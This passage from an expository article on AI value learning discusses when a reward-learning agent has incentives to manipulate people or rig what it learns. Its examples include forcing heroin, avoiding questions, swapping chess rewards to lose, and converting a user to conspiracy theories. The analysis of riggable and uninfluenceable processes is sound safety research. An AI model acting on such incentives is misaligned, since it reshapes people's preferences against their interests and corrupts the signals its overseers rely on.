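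A follow-up post, *Heroin model*, works this version out. The AI either forces heroin on someone or leaves her alone, and her response can range from strongly seeking heroin to strongly avoiding it. The AI considers five simple attitudes, from strong liking to strong dislike, and 20 conditional ones, such as strongly liking heroin if someone forces it on her and mildly disliking it otherwise. It assumes that her response is always rational. At first it gives 45% to mild dislike and 45% to strong dislike. Even if the remaining 10% all went to strong liking, forcing heroin on her would have a value of

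$$0.45 \times (-2) + 0.45 \times (-1) + 0.1 \times 2 = -1.15$$

and leaving her alone a value of 1.15, so the AI leaves her alone.

Then, before acting, the AI learns that people desperately seek more heroin if it is forced on them and moderately avoid it if left alone. Of the 25 attitudes, only the conditional one just described predicts both responses, so the AI becomes certain of it. Under that attitude, forcing heroin on someone is worth 2 and leaving her alone is worth 1, so the AI forces it on her, which is worse than what it would have done without the more accurate information.

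One way to test whether this is manipulation is to suppose that the AI will never see the person's response. In Taylor's reconstruction, the AI would then have no report to learn from, so its estimate would stay at 0.4, giving heroin would score −1, and it would refrain. Its reason for giving heroin was the evidence this would produce. In *Heroin model*, the AI has already reached a conclusion about her preferences before it acts, so it would force heroin on her even if it never observed her again. It is acting consistently on a badly wrong model of people, not trying to change its own beliefs.

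The post similarly says that, from the AI's perspective, her preferences are an unchangeable fact, while someone with a better model would see the AI changing them to make them easier to satisfy. In the better model, heroin overwrites what she wanted and everyone who receives it seeks more, so her craving would be no evidence of her original preferences. But according to *Heroin model*, the AI cannot discover this from behaviour, because its assumption that she is rational fits any behaviour if the preferences are complicated enough. Mindermann and Armstrong later formalised this difficulty as a theorem.

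A commenter on *Heroin model* found a gap in the argument. The person in the example does not decide whether the AI forces heroin on her, so her behaviour cannot show whether she prefers that to being left alone. If her utility were 3 lower in every outcome where the AI has forced heroin on her, she would behave exactly as before. But forcing it would then be worth −1 and leaving her alone would still be worth 1, so the AI would leave her alone. The AI's choice therefore depends on which of these utility functions its prior favours, and the post assumes an answer through the numbers it uses.

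The author replied that her strong craving was meant to show that utility was higher with heroin. The commenter asked why it did not instead show that going without was unpleasant, and the author agreed that this was a good point. The commenter also suggested looking at events she can influence. If some event always accompanies forced heroin and she never tries to cause or prevent it, a rationality model should imply that she values both situations about equally, which leaves the AI no incentive to choose heroin for her.

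The same discussion in *Heroin model* includes a case closer to manipulation. Once the person is addicted, the AI could try to confirm any reward function $r$ it chose by offering her more heroin for agreeing that $r$ is her true one. A rational addict would agree whatever her other preferences were, so if the AI's likelihood includes the offer, it learns nothing about $r$ from her agreement. The manipulation works only if the AI predicts her answer with a model that includes the offer and interprets that answer with a likelihood that leaves the offer out. These are the two inconsistent models in Taylor's reconstruction.

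So Armstrong's version identifies a real danger, but not the one he first described. The person suffers the same harm in both cases, but the remedies differ. Making $P$ and $Q$ agree fixes Taylor's version. In *Heroin model*, $P$ and $Q$ already agree on everything anyone could observe, so only a better assumption about what heroin does to people would help.

### Christiano's two conditions

In another branch of the thread, Christiano asked Armstrong to consider a designer who wrongly assumes that people are perfectly reliable, so that anyone who says she likes death really does. The AI could easily get someone to say this. If its model includes its own influence on her words, the AI will not treat them as evidence of what she wants. If the model omits that influence, the AI does not expect its actions to change what she says, so it has no reason to try to influence her. Christiano could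 find no case in between, and said he could not construct any Bayesian agent that would manipulate people in this way, however wrong its model.

He saw only two ways for the problem to arise. A designer could specify directly how the AI should update on observations, without modeling how those observations come about, or could specify a model in which the AI's actions cause the user's preferences. He told Armstrong that neither seemed like something designers would do.

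The rule that whatever people say about their preferences is true illustrates the first condition. Christiano distinguished adopting this rule from believing that people are perfectly reliable. Under the rule, with the predictor from Taylor's example, giving heroin scores 5. Under the belief, people's words track preferences they already have, so nobody can influence those words. An AI with that belief and a prior of 0.4 expects only 40% of people to say they like heroin, whether or not they have received it. Giving heroin then scores −1, so the AI doesn't give it.

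Armstrong accepted only part of this. He agreed that influencing what people say is impossible under the assumption of perfect reliability, but said that the resulting behaviour can look like influence to anyone with a better model. If someone threatens a woman with a gun and orders her to report that she is perfectly happy, a sensible model implies that she is lying, while the assumption of rationality implies that she enjoys being threatened. As in *Heroin model*, the failure is that the AI holds a false belief consistently.

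The second condition can apply to a single, consistent generative model. Suppose the AI believes, correctly, that 90% of people who receive heroin come to like it, and its designer has told it to satisfy whatever preferences the person ends up with. Giving heroin then scores $0.9 \times 5 - 0.1 \times 5 = 4$. The AI uses no separate predictor and makes no mistake about people. To avoid this, the designer has to tell the AI to satisfy the preferences the person had before it acted. Christiano regarded this as the usual assumption. Armstrong replied that it is hard to ensure and that most proposals for learning values violate it.

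Taylor's reconstruction fits Christiano's first condition better than it might seem to, because the planner treats the posteriors as a fixed update rule and never uses the likelihood in $Q$ to predict anything.

### Reasons to keep a separate predictor

Christiano found the use of two models odd in itself, because one model would usually include preferences as a hidden part of its structure. He asked Armstrong what kind of object $Q$ was. At first, he could make sense of the proposal only by taking $P$ as a distribution over observations and $Q$ as a distribution over preferences given observations, which is an inverse specification. Armstrong answered that $P$ only predicts what people will do and is useless for finding out what they value. $Q$ is a way of deducing preferences from behaviour, such as "everything the human does is rational" or "everything the human does is random". Armstrong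 would normally want several such models, and would update them on observations.

At the end of that branch of the thread, Christiano asked again whether Armstrong was specifying a distribution over preferences given observations, or a distribution over observations given preferences, followed by inference. He assumed the latter, in which case $Q$ also predicts behaviour. He therefore asked why the system wouldn't plan with $Q$ too, and whether anyone had proposed using separate models. He argued that if $Q$ is bad, the system will perform badly until someone improves $Q$ or drops the whole approach, and that adding $P$ does not look promising.

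One answer is that designers often have $P$ already. A neural network trained to imitate people can forecast their behaviour without containing any variable that represents what they want. Christiano's thought experiment about the easy goal inference problem starts from a perfect predictor of this kind. Everitt and Hutter likewise start from the predictor because model-based reinforcement learners already have one. A designer who began with the prior over utility functions would also have to specify how each state of the world might distort the reward signal. Everitt and Hutter doubt she could do this when the system represents states in a form she cannot read, as a neural network does.

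The separate predictor may also be much more accurate. A clinic that gives patients an opioid has to plan for many of them asking for more, but Taylor's one-model AI would predict that fewer than half will say they like the drug. A designer who discarded a good predictor to keep her system consistent would make the system worse at any task that requires anticipating what people will do.

She could try using $P$ to forecast outcomes and the prior in $Q$ to evaluate them, without letting the system count on evidence it hasn't seen yet. In Taylor's example this gives the right answer, −1. But Everitt and Hutter point out that a system that never changes its prior never learns. A system that updates after each observation but always plans with its present beliefs has a reason to avoid learning. Suppose the AI can ask the person about heroin before deciding. There is a 44% chance that the person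 says "I like it" and the AI then gives her heroin, which is worth −1 by its present beliefs. Asking therefore scores −0.44, while staying ignorant scores 0. A system that evaluates each outcome with the beliefs it would then hold, as Dewey's value learner does, scores asking at $0.44 \times 25/11 = 1$, so it asks.

Everitt and Hutter prefer to make the two models agree. The designer picks a few situations in which she is sure that the evidence is sound, and solves for the prior that would make the preference model's forecasts match the predictor's there. If $P$ predicts that 44% of people who have never taken heroin will say they like the idea, and reports are 80% reliable, the prior $q$ must satisfy

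$$0.8q + 0.2(1-q) = 0.44$$

so $q$ is 0.4. In their toy problem, with seven possible rewards and ten utility functions, two well-chosen situations were enough to recover the whole prior. A later disagreement between the models, such as 1 against 0.44 after heroin, would then warn the designer that one of them is wrong about that situation.

In that toy problem, an honest reward signal equals the true utility, so the likelihood is known. With human reports, the designer has to supply the 80% herself. If the right figure is 70%, the same forecast gives a prior of 0.35, and she cannot work out which figure to use even from a perfect predictor's forecasts. Christiano made a similar point when he told Armstrong that specifying a separate $Q$ looked no easier than building a single model with preferences inside it. He also doubted that anyone could build the single model.

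## When the agent can influence what it learns

An agent that keeps asking questions and acting on the answers has many chances to steer its own learning. Armstrong calls this *motivated value selection*. The agent could do this without lying or threatening anyone, by asking the person most likely to give a convenient answer, waiting until that person is tired, or wording the question in a leading way.

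The agent in his example gives even odds to two utility functions, one that counts cakes and one that counts deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it may first ask its programmer which is moral. Suppose it has worked out that the programmer will say "cake". If it asks, it will value only cakes, so it will bake one and score 1. If it doesn't ask, it will keep its even odds, cause three deaths and score 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it doesn't ask. If it could instead bake three cakes or cause one death, it would give up some utility to be told "cake". In both versions the agent already knows the answer, but its update rule doesn't use the answer until the programmer gives it.

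### Rewards that depend on the environment

Armstrong and colleagues state this problem in general form. Their agent learns its reward function while pursuing it, so it can optimise the feedback people give. Their learning process $P(R \mid h_n, \rho)$ depends on the complete history, including the agent's own actions, so the reward function the agent learns can depend on its policy.

The alternative is to make the reward depend on the environment. An environment $\mu$ gives the probability of each observation after any history and action. The agent starts with a prior $\xi$ over environments and updates it by Bayes' rule. The designer specifies a rule $\eta$ that gives the probability of each reward function in each environment, $P(R \mid \eta, \mu)$. The agent never observes $\mu$ directly, so it averages over the environments that are still possible:

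$$P(R \mid h_n, \eta, \xi) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi)$$

A learning process is *uninfluenceable* for a prior $\xi$ if some $\eta$ produces all of its probabilities through this equation. The agent's actions can then affect how much it learns, but not which reward function is correct.

The equation implies a joint distribution over environments, rewards and histories. For an agent with policy $\pi$, it is

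$$P(\mu, R, h_n \mid \pi) = P(\mu \mid \xi)\,P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\,P(h_n \mid \mu, \pi)$$

and summing over the environments gives a prior and a likelihood:

$$P(R) = \sum_{\mu} P(\mu \mid \xi)\,P(R \mid \eta, \mu), \qquad P(h_n \mid R, \pi) = \sum_{\mu} P(\mu \mid R)\,P(h_n \mid \mu, \pi)$$

These are the two halves of a generative specification. The policy affects what the agent observes, but $P(R)$ is the same for every policy, so preferences help determine observations without being affected by them. Conversely, a designer who already has a generative specification can build a learning process from it. She includes what the person wants in her description of the environment, and $\eta$ maps that description to the preference. Her process is uninfluenceable as long as the preference is fixed and the agent uses the same model to predict observations.

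### One rule under three priors

In the example of the child who asks one parent about a career and adopts the answer, Armstrong and colleagues assume that a banker's rewards are easier to earn. The banker reward $R_B$ is worth 10 and the doctor reward $R_D$ is worth 1. There are four possible environments, one for each combination of answers that the parents would give. The rule for turning an answer into a reward stays the same throughout, and only the child's prior over environments changes:

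| What the child believes about the parents | Chance of ending up with $R_B$ by asking the mother | Chance by asking the father | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either career is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| Their answers are independent and even | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker, the father doctor | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

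If the parents agree, $\eta$ gives the banker reward probability 1 in worlds where both would say banker and 0 in worlds where both would say doctor. The right career is then already a fact about the world, and either parent can reveal it.

If their answers are independent and even, no $\eta$ can reproduce the rule. Let $x$ be the probability of the banker reward in the environment where the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor. Suppose the child asks the mother and hears "banker". The father's answer is still unknown, so the environment is equally likely to be one where both would say banker or one where only the mother would. The child's rule makes the banker reward certain, so

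$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,P(R_B \mid \eta, \text{both say banker}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,x = 1$$

Neither probability can exceed 1, so $x = 1$. Now suppose the child asks the father instead and hears "doctor". Either both parents would say doctor, or the mother would have said banker. The rule now rules out the banker reward, so

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,P(R_B \mid \eta, \text{both say doctor}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,x = 0$$

and $x = 0$. The contradiction arises because, when the parents disagree, nothing in the environment settles which career is right. The child settles it by picking a parent.

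In the third case, the child knows what each parent will say, so the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask. Asking the mother is worth 10 and asking the father is worth 1. Armstrong and colleagues say this is not really learning.

The three cases differ in how the parents' answers are distributed. An inverse specification leaves out that distribution, so a reader who sees only the rule cannot tell which case applies.

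### Beliefs that stay the same on average

A process is *unriggable* if the agent's policy cannot change the reward function that it expects to learn. To state this exactly, Armstrong and colleagues average the candidate reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after a complete history:

$$e_\rho(h_n) = \sum_R P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\,R$$

The process is unriggable if, starting from any partial history $h_m$, the expected value of $e_\rho(h_n)$ is the same for every policy. One can then define $e_\rho$ for partial histories too, and it forms a *martingale*, a quantity whose expected future value equals its present value:

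$$e_\rho(h_m) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid h_m a, \xi)\; e_\rho(h_m a o) \quad \text{for every action } a$$

This condition extends the averaging condition on posteriors to every step and every action. Armstrong earlier proposed a similar condition for the probabilities of utility functions, called "conservation of expected ethics". If an agent satisfies the condition and knows it will hear "cake" if it asks, it must already value cake, so it gains nothing by not asking. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because the expected reward function depends only on the environment.

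The martingale property fixes only an average, which still leaves room for manipulation. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that is about to play chess. A coin toss gives it white or black, and it gets a reward of 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two sides' reward functions, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Whether or not it swaps them, it has an even chance of ending up with the reward for a white win, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps.

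Armstrong's earlier paper has a similar case. The agent can make three of the easy option or one of the hard option, and it will learn before it acts whether cake or death is the easy one. If it asks a reliable source which option is moral, the source will say it is the hard one, so the agent will make one of that and score 1. If it doesn't ask, it will make three of the easy option, which it gives an even chance of being moral, for an expected score of 1.5. The agent therefore avoids asking, even though asking leaves the expected probability of each utility function at one half.

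He therefore proposed a stricter condition, under which the agent's actions must not change the expected probability of any utility function given any fact. The chess agent fails because, if the coin lands heads, the reward for a white win has probability 1 without the swap and 0 with it. The child whose parents answer independently also fails, since in the environment where they disagree, the career depends on which parent the child asks. Armstrong did not know how to design an agent that meets this condition, and thought it might be too strong to be useful.

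### From unriggable to uninfluenceable

Armstrong and colleagues prove that any unriggable process matches some uninfluenceable one, if the set of possible environments is large enough. The two processes predict the same observations and have the same average reward function after every history. A policy's value depends only on these predictions and average rewards, so both processes lead to the same optimal behaviour.

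When the parents' answers are independent, the four environments are already enough, but the rewards have to change:

| Parents' answers | Reward in the matching uninfluenceable process |
|---|---|
| Both banker | $\tfrac{3}{2}R_B - \tfrac{1}{2}R_D$ |
| One of each | $\tfrac{1}{2}R_B + \tfrac{1}{2}R_D$ |
| Both doctor | $\tfrac{3}{2}R_D - \tfrac{1}{2}R_B$ |

After the mother says "banker", the first two rows are equally likely and their rewards average to $R_B$, as the original rule requires. The contradiction disappears because the correct reward no longer has to be either $R_B$ or $R_D$. But when both parents say "banker", the new reward penalises success as a doctor, which neither parent asked for.

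The theorem does not fix the chess agent's behavior. In the chess example, the larger set includes environments in which the coin would land heads if the agent swapped the rewards and tails if it didn't. With suitable mixtures of the two rewards, the process becomes uninfluenceable, but the agent still swaps the rewards and loses on purpose. An uninfluenceable process guarantees only that the agent is learning about its environment. The designer determines whether the reward that $\eta$ assigns to that environment is one that anyone wants.

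### Giving up reward with certainty

Riggable processes have a further problem. Suppose the mother will say banker, the father will say doctor, and asking the mother costs 1 under either reward function:

| | Under the banker reward | Under the doctor reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father is better whichever reward is correct. But the agent scores each choice by the reward it would adopt afterward, which gives 9 for the mother and 1 for the father, so it asks the mother. Armstrong and colleagues call choosing an option that is worse whichever reward is correct "sacrificing reward with certainty". They prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never sacrifices reward in this way. For any riggable process, the reward functions can be replaced, without changing how the process updates, so that the best policy does sacrifice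 reward with certainty.

### The counterfactual remedy

Suppose we tell an agent to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now. It can write the reward itself. If we instead tell it to maximise what someone would have written if we had never turned the agent on, it can still write its own message, but the message is no evidence of what the envelope would have contained. Armstrong and colleagues use this idea to make any learning process uninfluenceable. The designer picks a default policy $\pi_0$, and the correct reward is the one the agent would have learned by following it:

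$$P(R \mid \eta_{\pi_0}, \mu) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi_0, \mu)\,P(R \mid h_n, \rho)$$

If the default is to ask the mother, the correct reward is the one she would name. The agent may ask the father instead, but his answer matters only as evidence of what she would say.

They tested this remedy in a grid of twelve squares. The agent can pick up money just to the north, worth 10 under the banker reward, or a stethoscope just to the south, worth 1 under the doctor reward. The father is one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. Each turn costs 0.1. An agent that asks neither parent gives each reward a probability of one half. Armstrong and colleagues trained a standard agent, which used the original rule, and a counterfactual agent, whose default policy was to go to the mother. They ran Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, 1,000 times for each setting.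 They counted the mother's answer as correct when they calculated the true rewards:

| What the agents know about the parents | Standard agent's own estimate | Standard agent's true reward | Counterfactual agent's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Answers are independent and even | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
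| They agree, either answer equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first setting, both agents collect the money, but the standard agent first visits the mother to hear an answer it could already predict. In the second, it knows that either parent would say "doctor", so it asks neither and takes the money. In the third, it asks the father because he is closer, and picks up the wrong object whenever the mother would have disagreed.

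The comparison in the third setting depends on treating the mother's answer as correct. If the father's answer were correct instead, the standard agent would earn 5.2 and the counterfactual agent only 2.25. The first two settings are stronger evidence, because the pointless visit lowers reward under either reward function, and there is no dispute about who is right when both parents say doctor.

Under this remedy, the designer still has to choose a default policy and define "asking" and "parent" so that the agent cannot satisfy the definitions in an unintended way. Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To protect against manipulation, designers therefore have to decide a great deal in advance, when they know least about how the system will behave.

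In his earlier paper, Armstrong suggested compensating the agent instead. When it switches from utility function $u$ to $v$, it receives the utility it would have expected under $u$ if the switch had failed, minus the utility it expects under $v$. An agent that expects 3 under $u$ and 1 under $v$ gets an extra 2, so it has no reason to block the switch or bring it about. But this agent has no reason to seek out better values, and it will sacrifice anything it will value later for a tiny gain in what it values now.

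### When the AI changes what people want

An uninfluenceable process treats the person's preferences as a fact about the environment that the agent can discover but not change. The main objection is that an AI system may change them. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review research from psychology and economics in which people form preferences partly by acting on them. After a choice, people often place more value on the option they picked and less on the one they rejected, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. Kanwal and Tran argue that AI systems inevitably take part in this process, so designers should regulate how a system shapes people's preferences as well as whether it satisfies them.

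*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system that seems to serve a user's wishes gradually shifts them towards commercially or politically useful ones. The paper argues that personalised systems could do this, and the research that Kanwal and Tran review is mostly about human choice, tools and media in general. Neither measures how much current AI systems change what people want.

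Experiments can more easily show that a system changes what people report than that it changes what they want. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) compared two wordings of a question about two paths for a vehicle. Some participants were asked "Which path do you prefer?" and others were asked which path they preferred "to start with". The second wording was meant to bring answers closer to one model of how people compare paths, but it significantly shifted them towards a different model. A change of wording may alter answers without altering what people want. A designer can account for that in the likelihood, but accounting for a lasting change in the preferences themselves takes more than that.

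Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, represent the change directly. The person has a cognitive state $\theta_t$ at each time $t$, which determines her reward function $R_{\theta_t}$. It includes her beliefs and emotions, because existing methods cannot fully separate these from her preferences. The transition function covers the person as well as the world:

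$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

A generative specification for someone whose preferences can change therefore needs a prior over $\theta_0$, a likelihood for what she does in each cognitive state, and a model of how the AI's actions change that state.

Suppose that 40% of guests like tea, and that serving tea to a guest for a week leads half of those who disliked it to like it, while the others keep their tastes. After the week, 70% of guests who had tea like it. The host's policy has no effect on how many guests liked tea at the start, but it does affect how many like it at the end:

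| | Host serves tea all week | Host does not |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that a guest liked tea at the start | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Probability that a guest likes tea at the end | 0.70 | 0.40 |

Once the host has chosen a policy, her average belief after hearing a guest's report still equals her belief before it. If she serves tea and guests report their current taste truthfully 80% of the time, 62% will say "I like it" at the end of the week. The probability that a guest likes tea now is 0.90 after that report and 0.37 after "I don't". Weighted by how often guests give each report, these average to 0.70. But this average is no longer guaranteed to be the same for every policy. If only a final cup counts, and it is worth 1 to a guest who likes tea and −1 to one who doesn't, serving tea all week and then offering the cup has an expected value of 0.4 by the guest's final taste and −0.2 by her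 original taste. Serving no tea has a value of 0 by either taste. As in the heroin example, an agent that aims to satisfy final tastes has a reason to change them.

The guarantee holds again if the host aims at the guest's original taste, but a week of tea weakens the evidence about that taste. If the guest says "I like it" at the end of the week, the probability that she originally liked tea is 0.52, compared with 0.73 if she had said so at the start. An inverse specification has to include the same effect in its table, with an entry for each combination of treatment and report, and its designer has to decide which of the guest's tastes the entries describe.

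The designer also has to learn how preferences change. Carroll and colleagues outline a method that infers the reward functions of many people in different cognitive states and uses records of their behaviour to estimate the transitions between those states. In addition to assumptions about human error, the method assumes that different people can share the same cognitive states, that these states change in the same way for everyone, and that the training records show which state each person is in.

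### Which preferences count

Even a complete and accurate model would not settle whose side to take when a person's earlier and later preferences conflict. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and if it then does nothing, he returns to normal. His two reward functions disagree:

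| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his normal state | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

If the AI scores each step by Bob's preferences at that step, doing nothing for three steps scores 30, while showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the AI converts him. If it planned over only two steps, it would leave him alone, so a short planning horizon can remove the incentive. But a short horizon can also encourage clickbait, which raises engagement immediately and loses the user's trust later.

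Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either rewards undesirable influence in some cases or is too cautious to be practical. Five of them are:

| Preferences the AI tries to satisfy | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | The AI converts Bob if it plans far enough ahead |
| Those the person has at the end | The AI converts Bob even over a single step |
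| Those the person had at the start | If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the AI keeps him one |
| Those the person would have had without the AI | The AI cannot help people improve on how they would have developed anyway |
| All of them, with no action worse than inaction by any | Inaction may be the only option |

If the default policy is to do nothing, Armstrong and colleagues' remedy uses something close to the preferences a person would have had without the AI. The AI cannot influence those preferences or the ones the person had at the start. But an AI that serves either set may still have a reason to change the person. Carroll and colleagues imagine Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves his original ambition will encourage him to become a poet and stay one, even though this is a loss of 10 per step by his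 later preferences. The AI has no incentive to manipulate what it learns about his original ambition, but satisfying that ambition still changes him.

Carroll and colleagues argue that the designer still faces this choice if she treats $\theta$ as part of the state and writes a single reward function that depends on it, because she must decide which cognitive state should evaluate each step. If she uses the current one, she has chosen the first objective in the table.

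They also give an example that has the same numbers as Bob's but a different story. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and doesn't want an AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. If it nudges her anyway, she becomes energetic and is glad it did. Many people would side with Bob's original preferences and Diana's later ones, but the two models are mathematically identical, so no formula applied to the model alone can give both answers. The most cautious objective, which requires every version of the person to find an action at least as good as inaction, permits only inaction in both cases. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when no action passes this test, designers should consider whether to build the system at all.
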